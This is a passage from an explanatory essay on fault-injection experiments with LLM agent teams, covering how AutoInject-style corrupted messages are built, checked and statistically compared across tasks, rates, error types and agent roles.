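If the rewriter changes 60 km/h to 80 km/h, the last sentence still gives the right answer. A teammate who reads only that sentence isn't misled, and one who reads everything can see the contradiction. An agent that had made this mistake itself would have gone on to write 400 km. This may be one reason GPT-3.5 teams lost far fewer points to AutoInject in mathematics than in code, where the program has to execute the wrong line.

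In code, the contradiction may be between the program and the text around it. Camel's instructions require the assistant to include detailed explanations with its Python code. If AutoInject corrupts a line of code but leaves the explanation unchanged, a reviewer who compares the two may notice the mismatch, but one who trusts the explanation may wrongly believe the code is correct.

Jia and colleagues, who built the MAS-FIRE framework, list hallucinations, misinterpreted instructions and reasoning drift as typical failures of agent teams that raise no runtime exception. Rewriting single lines can imitate a hallucinated fact fairly well, but it poorly imitates a misinterpreted instruction, which affects the whole message, or drift, which builds up over several steps. An injector that adapts its errors to the context, like the one Kong and colleagues built for Aegis, could keep a message consistent,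 but P_e would then no longer simply be a share of lines.

### Errors that do nothing, and errors that cancel out

The rewriter can follow its instruction and still do no damage, either because it replaces a line with an equivalent one or because the line has no effect on the result, such as a description of the function, which Python ignores. In mutation testing, where programmers make small changes to a program to see whether their tests detect them, a change that leaves the program's behaviour the same is called an "equivalent mutant". In general, no automatic method can find all of them.

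An example that Huang and colleagues print to illustrate AutoInject shows how easily this happens. A Camel agent has written a function, `fib(n)`, for the nth Fibonacci number. The function has special cases for n = 1 and n = 2 and computes the rest in a loop. For n = 1 it returns 0, which Huang and colleagues mark as an error already present before the injection. AutoInject then changes two neighbouring lines, so that the special case "if n is 2, return 1" becomes "if n is 3, return 2". Working through the code gives these results:

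| Version of the function | fib(1) | fib(2) | fib(3) | fib(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The agent's original code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the condition changed, from 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the returned value changed, from 1 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both changed, as AutoInject did | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The changed condition alone has no effect, because the loop already returns 1 for both n = 2 and n = 3. The changed return value alone makes the function worse. Together, the two injected errors improve the function, because it now gives the right answer for n = 3 and keeps every right answer it gave before.

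Part of the reason is that the agent's original function was already wrong for every positive n except 2. If a benchmark scores programs only as right or wrong, injecting an error into a program that already fails can't directly lower the score. This applies to many injected errors on tasks where the faulty agent's own work is often wrong. Those errors can still affect the score by changing what the teammates do next. In this example, a teammate's complaint about the injected error led the agent to also fix its original mistake at n = 1.

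Syntactic errors interact more simply, because one missing colon stops the whole program from running. If nobody repairs such a program, raising P_e from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't change its score, but it does make the errors easier for a reviewer to notice and more laborious to fix.

### Rounding in short messages

A share of 0.2 is easy to apply to 20 lines but not to three. The number of lines that AutoInject replaces in a short message depends on how it rounds:

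| Lines or sentences in the message | Exact share at P_e = 0.2 | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Translation is most exposed to this problem because the text to translate is a single sentence. AutoInject at 20% must either leave a one-sentence message unchanged or make all of it wrong.

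Huang and colleagues' results offer some hints about the rule. The Fibonacci function has 12 lines as printed, and AutoInject changed two. This rules out rounding up, which would give three lines at the default rate of 0.2. AutoInject also lowered a single GPT-3.5 agent's translation score, so it must have changed at least some one-sentence answers. Rounding down or to the nearest whole number would have left them all unchanged. Rounding down with a minimum of one line per message would fit both observations, as would deciding on every line separately with probability 0.2.

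Those two rules affect short messages very differently. At a nominal rate of 20%, a minimum of one error makes every one-sentence translation entirely wrong, while separate decisions leave four in five of them unchanged and leave a five-line function unchanged about a third of the time. Separate decisions keep the average share of wrong lines at exactly P_e for any message length, but the share varies more from one message to the next. With either rule, the researcher should report the share of lines that was actually wrong.

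### What the faulty agent remembers

AutoInject intercepts a message after the agent has written it. The agent's own history could then contain either the original message or the corrupted one, and which one it contains can determine the outcome.

In Camel, for example, the assistant is instructed to copy out the code it has just written, word for word, when the user declares the task complete. (Huang and colleagues list the user as the agent that gives the final result, but the code comes from this copy.) If the assistant's history contains the original code and AutoInject exempts the final message, the team delivers clean code even if no agent noticed the error. If the history contains the corrupted code, the assistant copies the error into the final result.

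AutoInject lowers Camel's score on code, which suggests that the corrupted version stays in the history. But the score could also fall because a user who reads corrupted code asks for changes that spoil the original.

A simulation of a faulty agent should keep the corrupted message in that agent's history, because an agent that has made a mistake can later read it, build on it, defend it or correct it. If the history contains the clean version instead, the situation resembles a message garbled in transit more than an agent that makes mistakes. For example, when a tester complains that the loop skips the first price, the agent looks back and finds a loop that includes it. The agent may then reply that the code is fine, or it may "repair" a correct line and add a real error to the injected one.

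### Whether errors return after a repair

In teams that exchange several messages, the researcher also has to decide what happens when the agent sends a new version of its work. Each policy simulates a different kind of bad colleague:

- **New lines each time.** AutoInject makes a fresh draw for every message. The tester gets one line corrected, and the next version is wrong somewhere else. This resembles an agent that is careless at a steady rate.
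- **One injection only.** AutoInject corrupts one message and then stops. The error stays until somebody removes it, and a repair is final. This resembles a single slip.
- **The same error again.** The injector reinstates the error whenever the agent corrects it. This resembles a misconception that the agent can't shake off, such as a belief that lists are numbered from 1.

Huang and colleagues write that AutoInject selects messages with probability P_m, which implies a fresh decision for each message. P_m then determines both how often the agent errs and how well it can respond to criticism. The agent needs on average 1 / (1 − P_m) attempts to send a clean message, which is 1.25 at P_m = 0.2 and 2.5 at P_m = 0.6. At the default of 1.0 it never sends one, so the team can recover only if another agent fixes the code or the exempt final message happens to contain a clean version. The default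 is therefore a harsh test of teams that rely on sending work back to its author.

### Checking the injected text

Most of these problems are cheap to detect if the injector saves each message before and after corruption. For code, a script can do nearly all the checking:

- Compare the original and rewritten lines, ignoring spaces and comments, and ask the rewriter for another version if they are identical.
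- Parse the corrupted program. A program with only semantic errors should parse if the original did, and one with a syntactic error should not.
- Look for new comments, especially any that mention a bug or a correction.
- Run both versions on the task's tests, without showing the team the results, and record whether the original passed and whether the corrupted version fails.
- Log the number and position of the changed lines, the number of corrupted messages, and the random seed that would reproduce the draw.

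Checking injected errors in text requires more judgement. In mathematics, a script can check whether the final answer in the message has changed. For translation, it can score the sentence before and after the injection with the experiment's own measure. In text evaluation, a person should read a sample, since a sentence with its meaning reversed may still support the same verdict.

The researcher should keep errors that turn out to be harmless. It's reasonable to replace a rewrite that is identical to the original, because no error was injected. But redrawing errors until the program fails its tests would favour damaging ones, just as Aegis does by keeping only failed runs. The researcher should instead report what share of the injected errors broke working code. If only half of them did, a team may have lost few points because it faced few damaging errors.

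## Designing the comparison so that the result means something

Suppose a team solves 60% of its problems normally and 48% when an injector corrupts one member's messages. The injected errors may have caused the whole 12-point drop, or some of it may come from the way the injector rewords messages, the choice of problems, or luck in a single run. The researcher needs more than two runs to separate these causes.

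### The runs a sound test needs

| Run | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Team without injected errors | That the team would have failed these problems anyway |
| Team with injected errors | Nothing by itself; this is the run to explain |
| Single agent without injected errors | That one agent would do as well as the whole team |
| Single agent with injected errors | That the team did well only because the errors were mild |
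| Team with paraphrased lines | That the rewriting does the damage, with or without an error |

The clean team's messages should pass through the same software as the faulty team's. Zhou and colleagues run the messages of their clean runs through the same interception code, using an operation that leaves each message unchanged. If the code itself delays or damages messages, it affects both teams equally.

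Huang and colleagues ran both single-agent controls with GPT-3.5. These are the averages over their four tasks:

| | Clean | With AutoInject | Points lost | Share of the clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.02 | 31.71 | 16.31 | 34% |
| Teams | 52.78 | 43.71 | 9.07 | 17% |

The errors were clearly harmful, and teams lost about half as much to them as a lone agent did. Part of that difference comes from where the errors are injected rather than from error correction. AutoInject doesn't corrupt the message that contains a team's final result, but it has to corrupt a single agent's final result because that is the agent's only message. A closer match would corrupt the single agent's first draft, let the agent revise it, and leave the revision unchanged.

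The clean single agent scored 48.02 on average, higher than the 43.71 of teams with a faulty member. Nearly all of that gap comes from code, where the single agent scored 58.41 and the faulty teams 39.15. The faulty teams scored slightly higher than the single agent in mathematics and text evaluation, and slightly lower in translation.

### A paraphrase that adds no error

AutoInject changes more than the correctness of a line. The new line comes from a different writer, which may choose other variable names, drop a comment or clash with the surrounding text. A teammate could react to any of these differences.

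In a paraphrase control, the same rewriter rewrites the same randomly drawn lines but is instructed to keep their meaning. In code, `range(len(prices))` could become `range(0, len(prices))`. Running the task's tests on both versions would confirm that the program behaves the same. If the clean team scores 60, the paraphrased team 57 and the team with errors 48, then 9 of the 12 lost points come from the errors and 3 from the rewriting.

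Huang and colleagues compare runs with injected errors only to runs with no injection. This limitation matters most where injection *raised* a score, as it did in some debates. Huang and colleagues suggest that a large error can help agents break out of a repetitive discussion. If so, a harmless but surprising rewording might do the same. Adding control runs in which messages are paraphrased instead of corrupted would test that.

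It is unclear how much rewording alone lowers an agent team's success rate. In the ReliabilityBench experiments, Gupta altered the wording of tasks for single agents, and success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. But the altered tasks also contained irrelevant details and corrections partway through, so the fall can't be attributed to rewording alone.

### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark is a sample of the problems a team might face. If a team solves a share p of n problems, the usual 95% margin on that share is

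1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 60% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. For a score of 28% on the 50 problems of CIAR, the mathematics set, the margin is about 12 points.

Huang and colleagues report one mathematics result of this size. When AutoInject corrupted the solver in AgentVerse, the team solved 10 problems instead of 14, so its score fell from 28 to 20, a loss of more than a quarter. If the two scores came from separate samples of 50 problems, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be about 17 points.

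This objection does not apply to the larger effects. Camel's code score fell by about 33 points, from 62.20 to 29.27 (102 solved problems to 48), and the margin of error on that difference is only about 10 points.

### Comparing the same problems

Both versions of a team normally attempt the same problems, which allows a more precise comparison. Problems that both versions solve or both fail do not show which version is better, so McNemar's test uses only the problems that one version solves and the other fails. If the errors made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either version.

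A net loss of four problems can arise in several ways:

| Solved only by the clean team | Solved only by the faulty team | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.34 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the errors had no effect. Even in the most favourable case, it doesn't fall below the customary threshold of 0.05, so AgentVerse's fall from 28 to 20 can't establish on its own that the errors hurt the team. Losing six problems and gaining none would be enough (p = 0.03).

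The same net drop in score can be statistically significant or not, depending on how many problems were lost and how many were gained. MAD's code score fell from 62.2 to 53.7, a net loss of 14 problems out of 164. If MAD lost 14 problems and gained none, p is about 0.0001. If it lost 40 and gained 26, p is about 0.11. The two published scores are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the result for every problem.

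The same reasoning gives a rough sample size for a new experiment. Suppose that the team solves 12% of all problems only without the injected errors, and 4% only with them. Its success rate then falls by 8 percentage points, and the researcher needs nearly 200 problems for an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

McNemar's test requires a yes-or-no result for each problem. For translation, where each sentence has a score on a scale, a paired permutation test serves the same purpose. It randomly flips the sign of each sentence's score difference and checks how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average.

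### Repeating the runs

Even in a paired test, the result of a single run depends partly on chance. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites earlier work in which single-run scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points when researchers repeated the same test. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but may not eliminate it, and one different word early in a conversation can change what the team does in the rest of the run.

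Error injection also adds randomness, because the injector randomly chooses which messages and lines to corrupt. Even a deterministic team would score differently with a different draw, so each repetition should use a new random seed for the injector. Rerunning a fully deterministic system with the old seed produces the same text and no new evidence.

Running 50 problems three times each provides less information than running 150 problems once, because a hard problem is hard every time. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination of task and condition three times, then calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's repetitions together so that they weren't treated as new problems.

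### Measuring the damage

A team's resilience looks different depending on the measure:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Absolute drop | Clean score minus faulty score |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop divided by clean score |
| Clean-conditional loss | Of the tasks the clean team solved, the share the faulty team failed |
| Share of the loss recovered | Points regained with a corrective measure, divided by the absolute drop |
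| Adoption | Share of runs in which a later message or action treats the error as true |
| Silent failure | Share of failed runs in which nothing signalled at the time that something was wrong |

Comparing teams by the absolute drop in their scores penalises those that start high. On code, AutoInject lowered Self-collaboration's score by 35.3 points from 76.2, and MetaGPT's by 23.2 points from 50, so each lost 46% of its clean score. A report should give the absolute and relative drops, along with the clean score.

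The absolute and relative drops are both net figures, so tasks gained offset tasks lost. Clean-conditional loss, which Zhou and colleagues use, counts only the losses, as a share of the tasks the clean team solved. If a clean team solves 60 of 100 tasks, and injecting errors makes it fail 15 of those but solve 5 others, the absolute drop is 10 percentage points, the relative drop is 17%, and the clean-conditional loss is 25%.

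When results vary from run to run, clean-conditional loss can overstate the damage done by injected errors. A team with an 80% chance of solving each problem will fail about a fifth of the problems it has just solved when it tries them again, even if nobody injects anything. A harmless error would then appear to cause a 20% loss. To correct for this, a second clean run can measure how much of the loss occurs without injected errors.

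Tests of corrective measures can report the share of the lost score that was recovered. For example, AutoTransform lowered Self-collaboration's code score from 76.2 to 43.3, and two corrective measures together raised it to 75.0, recovering 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%. The percentage means little when the loss is small, because regaining two of four lost problems is a 50% recovery but could easily happen by chance.

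A silent failure rate needs a clearly stated denominator. Zhou and colleagues counted 1,722 silent failures, which were 20.7% of the failed runs but 15.6% of all injected runs with complete records.

### Whether the reader could have known better

An injector may schedule an error that no agent ever reads, because the run ends too soon or the faulty agent never sends the message. It would be wrong to count such a run as a success for the team's reviewers, so Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 of their 16,200 scheduled faults and analysed the 15,882 that arrived. The analysis should also exclude the clean runs paired with the excluded ones, because runs that end early may involve unusually easy or hard tasks.

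To correct an error, an agent also needs something that contradicts it. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, studied when that evidence appears. They tested single agents in two customer-service simulations, a shop and an airline, where the agent uses tools to look up and change a simulated customer's orders or reservations. They injected four kinds of fault:

- **ReturnDate** moves the return flight in a reservation to an earlier date, which the date of the outbound flight contradicts.
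- **PaySource** gives the wrong category of payment, but leaves the payment's identifier correct.
- **ItemOption** gives an ordered item the wrong option, which the product's own record can disprove.
- **WriteEffect** blocks a change to a reservation while the tool reports success. Looking up the reservation again exposes the fault.

He and colleagues counted something as contrary evidence only if it came from a source at least as authoritative as the false statement, concerned the same thing in the same state, was unaltered by the injection, and was enough to refute the statement given what the agent already knew. For each of their 120 cases, they also confirmed that an agent could obtain such evidence by ordinary means before using the false fact.

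The study covered five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model received the faulty version of a task only if it had first solved the clean version. This produced 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189 of them. The main analysis uses the first run of each model on each case.

WriteEffect gave the most telling result. Of 141 runs, 101 adopted the error, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In 44 of those 101, contrary evidence eventually appeared, but only 17 agents saw it before first using the false fact. The other 27 saw it afterwards. The percentages that He and colleagues give for each model make it possible to fill in the rest:

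| When contrary evidence appeared | Runs | Runs that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use of the fact | 57 | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The overall adoption rate of 72% understates how well the agents corrected errors. They adopted the error in only 30% of the runs in which they had the evidence in time. In all the other runs, they had seen nothing to contradict the tool's report, and they adopted the error every time.

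This comparison doesn't prove that timely evidence prevents adoption, because the agents chose whether to look. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of 30, but the two models may differ in other ways. An interface experiment by He and colleagues is more persuasive. Removing a cue to reread the reservation reduced the runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to none and raised adoption from 76 runs to all 115.

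Evidence against an error doesn't always prevent its adoption, however. With ReturnDate, the contradictory dates arrived in the same reply, yet the false one was adopted in all 149 runs. With PaySource, the evidence also arrived with the error, which was adopted in 89 of 150 runs.

Changing one's mind later is different from avoiding the error. In WriteEffect, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer endorsed the false claim at the end, while 14 of the 17 that saw it in time but adopted the error anyway still endorsed the claim. For this reason, He and colleagues separate *prevention*, *revision* and *repair*. An agent that privately revises its view hasn't repaired anything if the customer still believes the flight has changed.

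### When a team is "unable to correct" an error

SSCBench tested single agents, but its distinction also applies to teams. If the coder starts a loop at 1 instead of 0, a tester who receives the code but not the task description may be unable to tell which is right. If the tester approves the code, the team has failed to correct the error, but we can infer little from this about the tester's ability, because the same tester might catch the error immediately if given the description.

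If the evidence never reached anyone who could use it, the team needs to share information differently. If it arrived after the team had delivered the function, the check has to come earlier. The failure points to the reviewer's judgement only if the reviewer had the evidence in time and approved the code anyway. An agent that could have run a test and didn't is also a poor reviewer, but a stronger model may not fix that.

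The rate at which agents correct errors should be calculated only over runs in which they had seen evidence against the error. A result such as "reviewers accepted the error in 17 of the 57 runs in which they had seen contrary evidence" describes how well reviewers judge, while "the team adopted the error in 101 of 141 runs" describes how far errors spread. An experiment that logs only the final score can support neither claim. The log should record which observation would refute each injected error, when each agent received that observation, and when an agent first relied on the error.

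Somebody then has to read the logs, and using a language model for this is risky. In SSCBench, one model judge was given a description of the injected fault and how it could be refuted. It recognised adoption fairly well overall, but it marked 16 of the 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not adopted the error as adoptions. It evidently treated the presence of the fault as proof that the agent had relied on it. A judge's agreement with other models can also vary with the type of error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured its judge's agreement with two reference models at 0.87 for factual errors but 0.60 for hallucinations. A sample of human labels should include runs in which the team resisted the error.

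### How the error is delivered

An agent may respond differently to the same information, given at the same time, depending on where that information appears in its conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested this with failed tool calls and 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each failure had a known correct next step: repeat the call after a temporary fault, change it if the error message named a wrong value, or stop and tell the user if the tool denied permission.

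They then varied how the failure reached the model. Llama-3.3-70B, faced with errors it couldn't fix, stopped correctly at very different rates:

| Form of delivery | Failed call stays in the history? | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the tool's reply, with no advice | Yes | 95% |
| Note with advice at the end of the earlier user message | No | 2% |
| The same note in a new user message | Yes | 100% |

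The last two forms used identical text, including a sentence advising the model to stop. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 0 of 60 cases even with the stronger wording "Do not call any tool again." Placing a new user message after the failed exchange raised the count to 59 of 60.

These were extreme cases. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between the two forms of the note almost disappeared, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new message. The researchers also built the new-message form into the software that runs the models. On explicit errors in the ToolMaze benchmark, it raised success by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on the Loud/Quiet benchmark. The gains include the effect of the added advice, so they don't measure delivery alone.

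Unlike most injected errors, a failed tool call is plainly visible as an error. But the paper also cites an experiment on reasoning mistakes in which researchers kept a wrong claim identical and changed only the role it appeared under. Moving the claim from the model's own thoughts to another role, such as a user's message, raised explicit correction by 23 to 93 points.

Message format can affect any comparison between team structures. One framework may present a coder's message to the tester as a user's request, while another may present it as a tool's output or as part of a long transcript. If the team in the first framework catches more errors, the cause may be its structure or the message format. Researchers can test the effect of format by keeping the structure fixed and delivering the same corrupted message in each format.

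## How the rate, type and place of errors change the result

Huang and colleagues varied AutoInject's two rates on the HumanEval programming problems, with GPT-3.5 teams. These are the averages over their six systems:

| Messages corrupted (P_m) | Lines corrupted in each (P_e) | Expected share of all lines | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 64.73 | |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 60.57 | 4.16 |
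| 0.4 | 0.2 | 8% | 52.94 | 11.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% | 47.53 | 17.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 53.05 | 11.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 53.75 | 10.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 39.15 | 25.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 29.86 | 34.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 22.75 | 41.98 |

For the default setting (P_m = 1.0, P_e = 0.2), the paper's table of rates lists an average of 48.44, but the six scores in that row average 39.15, as in the paper's other tables. The misprint would make corrupting every message look no more harmful than corrupting 60% of them.

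The published scores fall by 4.2 points between P_m = 0 and 0.2, by 7.6 between 0.2 and 0.4, and by 5.4 between 0.4 and 0.6. A straight line from the clean score to the score at P_m = 1.0 passes within two points of every score in between. In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues instead describe a curve that drops most steeply between P_m = 0 and 0.2 and then levels off.

That's a little surprising for teams that exchange many messages, because even a low P_m exposes most of their runs to an error. At P_m = 0.2, roughly 87% of Camel's runs contain a corrupted message, yet Camel lost only 4.9 points, compared with 32.9 when AutoInject corrupted every message. Presumably Camel can repair a bad message as long as the next one has a good chance of being clean.

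With P_m at 1.0, raising the share of corrupted lines from 0 to 20% lowers the score by 25.6 points, going from 20 to 40% lowers it by another 9.3, and going from 40 to 60% by another 7.1. One wrong line is usually enough to make a program fail its tests, so additional wrong lines lower the score by less.

### Frequent errors and dense errors

Huang and colleagues conclude that a team is hurt more by an increase in the number of faulty messages than by an increase in the errors within each one. The fairest test compares settings with the same expected share of wrong lines. For example, a coder can get 12% of its lines wrong by making some errors in 60% of its messages ("frequent" below) or many errors in 20% of them ("dense").

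| System | 8%, frequent | 8%, dense | 12%, frequent | 12%, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 38.41 | 46.34 | 36.02 | 50.60 |
| Self-collaboration | 65.85 | 39.02 | 51.22 | 41.46 |
| Camel | 50.00 | 57.90 | 47.56 | 56.10 |
| SPP | 41.46 | 47.00 | 37.80 | 45.70 |
| MAD | 58.53 | 59.15 | 49.76 | 61.59 |
| AgentVerse | 63.41 | 68.90 | 62.80 | 67.07 |
| Average | 52.94 | 53.05 | 47.53 | 53.75 |

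On average, frequent errors did more harm than dense ones at 12%, as claimed, but the two tied at 8%. The tie comes entirely from Self-collaboration, which scored 27 points lower with dense errors than with frequent ones. The other five systems all did worse with frequent errors at both levels. Their averages at 8% were 50.4 for frequent errors and 55.9 for dense ones.

Self-collaboration's score of 39.02 is hard to explain. At P_e = 0.4, the team still solved 25% of the problems when AutoInject corrupted every message. If it does at least that well when only some messages are corrupted, an average of 39.02 requires about 73% of runs to contain a corrupted message. At P_m = 0.2, the coder would have to send about six messages per problem, which is a lot for a team whose messages are supposed to pass one way. Something may have gone wrong in the experiment, and it is worth repeating.

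So the claim is probably right for most of these systems. Much of the effect may come from arithmetic, though, rather than from anything the agents do. A low P_m leaves many runs untouched, and an untouched run scores what it would have scored anyway, however high P_e is. The team's average therefore can't fall below the clean score multiplied by the share of untouched runs, apart from chance variation:

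| Messages from the faulty agent | Lowest possible score at P_m = 0.2 | At P_m = 0.4 | At P_m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 38.8 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 33.1 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 21.2 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

If every faulty agent sent a single message, the dense scores of 53.05 and 53.75 would be just above the floor of 51.8. The dense curve would then be flat because nearly every run that could fail had already failed. The six systems send different numbers of messages, so this floor effect can't fully explain the result, but it flattens the dense curve and hardly affects the frequent one.

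Huang and colleagues offer another explanation for the flat part. They suggest that three systems scored higher at P_e = 0.6 than at 0.4 because other agents noticed so many errors in one message and asked for corrections. Chance explains these gains just as well, since they were only four to seven problems out of 164, and the other three systems lost two or three. When AutoInject corrupted every message, the same increase in P_e lowered the score of all six systems. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since asking for a correction helps only if the corrected message can be clean.

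### Rates in newer experiments

Gupta's experiments and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* both inject faults into the tool calls of newer models, but their rates aren't comparable with Huang and colleagues'. Gupta used two levels, 0 and 0.2, which give two points and no curve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a default fault rate of 20% per call, then allows up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that a call fails for good is therefore

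0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about one call in 50. The agent's program experiences the remaining faults only as delays. AutoInject's 20% involves no such retries, so two experiments "at 20%" can differ tenfold in how much error gets through.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) varies how long faults last, making them permanent, transient or intermittent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools. The paper bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. Persistence probably matters as much as the error rate, because a coding agent that repeats the same mistake after every objection may never deliver a working program.

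### Semantic and syntactic errors

At the default rates, Huang and colleagues found that semantic errors did more damage to code than syntactic ones:

| System | Clean | Semantic errors | Syntactic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 50.00 | 26.80 | 29.30 |
| Self-collaboration | 76.20 | 40.90 | 75.60 |
| Camel | 62.20 | 29.27 | 42.70 |
| SPP | 65.20 | 34.80 | 28.70 |
| MAD | 62.20 | 53.70 | 67.10 |
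| AgentVerse | 72.60 | 49.40 | 43.30 |
| Average | 64.73 | 39.15 | 47.78 |

Language models may recognise syntactic errors easily because such errors look unlike the code in their training data. A loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 looks like ordinary code, so a model has to understand the task to find the mistake.

Two-thirds of the average gap comes from Self-collaboration, which lost one problem to syntactic errors and 58 to semantic ones. It runs code through an external compiler, so its result reflects the compiler more than GPT-3.5's ability to spot a missing colon. Without Self-collaboration, the gap shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.4. SPP and AgentVerse, however, lost more to syntactic errors. This makes sense because a syntactic error that nobody repairs always stops the program, while a semantic error may affect only inputs that the tests don't include. Which type does more harm depends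 on whether the team has a reliable way to detect broken code.

Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of the semantic errors and found 23 indexing or range errors, 20 mathematical errors, 12 logical errors, 9 errors in the output, 6 infinite loops, 6 faulty function calls and 4 wrong starting values. Infinite loops and many faulty calls become obvious as soon as somebody runs the program, so semantic errors aren't always hidden. Scores by category would have been a better test of whether hidden errors are worse, but the paper doesn't give them.

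Single agents with newer models also cope better with visible faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses that tools returned to an agent and counted how many runs passed. Its tool-execution faults affect the running of the call, and its data-quality faults affect the data that come back. Each figure in this comparison of three of its five configurations covers 40 runs:

| Agent | Passed with tool-execution faults | Passed with data-quality faults |
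|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 |

Two of the three agents passed nearly every run with an execution fault but fewer than half of the runs with bad data. The third, Llama, did poorly with both.

### The task

Code suffered most from AutoInject with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o:

| Task | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-3.5, AutoInject | Share lost | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, AutoInject | Share lost |
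|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 64.73 | 39.15 | 40% | 81.70 | 60.15 | 26% |
| Mathematics | 30.14 | 25.25 | 16% | 54.30 | 44.59 | 18% |
| Translation | 69.98 | 67.74 | 3% | 71.18 | 71.09 | 0.1% |
| Text evaluation | 46.28 | 42.69 | 8% | 55.94 | 52.94 | 5% |

The code scores include two systems that were tested only on code, but leaving them out changes little. The other four GPT-3.5 teams lost 36% of their clean score on code.

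Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to rigour, arguing that small errors matter more in code and mathematics because these have objective standards. The scoring also contributes. A text-evaluation verdict has three possible values, so blind guessing would score about 33, and GPT-3.5 teams could lose only 13 points before reaching that level. In translation, even a single agent kept a BLEURT score of 61 after AutoInject corrupted its only message.

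One way to allow for this is to compare each team's loss with that of a single GPT-3.5 agent on the same task. The teams lost 82% as many points as the single agent in mathematics, 59% as many in code (25.6 points against 43.2), 41% in text evaluation and 31% in translation. By this measure, teams did worst in mathematics, but the single agent's loss there was only three questions, so the order of mathematics and code is uncertain.

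Zhou and colleagues found much sharper differences with newer models. They altered the evidence that one agent hands to the next, either by changing its content ("semantic corruption") or by leaving part of it out. All these teams had the same flat structure:

| Task | Failed after semantic corruption | Failed after partial content |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping website | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Reddit-style forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
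| Workplace tasks (TheAgentCompany) | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench) | 3.1% | 100.0% |

The same corruption nearly always caused failure in one setting and did almost no harm in another. But the percentages depend heavily on what counts as failure. Some tasks required the expected evidence along with the final answer, and in one forum run the team gave the right answer but still failed because three required fields were missing. The software teams in the last row also had a second path that carried the original evidence to the final decision, so their result doesn't prove that software teams can ignore false information.

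### Where the error enters

AutoInject normally corrupts the agent that does the main work. Huang and colleagues also tried the agents that give instructions: the user in Camel and the product manager in MetaGPT. Corrupting these agents lowered the code scores more than corrupting the assistant or the engineer. In Camel, the assistant's role is to follow the user's instructions, so it is badly placed to question them. (The paper describes this as a test of AutoTransform, but two of its scores, 29.3 and 26.8, match AutoInject's results for Camel and MetaGPT, so it's unclear which method produced them.)

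Xu and colleagues got a different ranking of roles when they gave one role at a time to a weaker model. Their project failed only when the weaker model was the engineer. The two results are compatible because the most important role depends on the kind of fault. A weaker model may plan a small project well enough but be unable to program it, whereas a corrupted plan is wrong however capable the planner is.

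The number of agents that receive the error directly also matters. Yu and colleagues gave teams questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and inserted factual errors either at a single agent (*localized exposure*) or in a shared input, where every agent that reads it receives the error (*common exposure*). They tested six ways of organising a team with each of three Qwen models, the largest of which has 122 billion parameters. Averaged over the six teams, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points under common exposure, depending on the model, and by about 2 to 4 points under localized exposure.

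The largest model had the highest clean accuracy in every team, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure. A better model doesn't help much if nobody in the team has seen the correct fact. One faulty coder is an example of localized exposure, but a wrong specification that the whole team reads is common exposure, so results from AutoInject shouldn't be applied to it.

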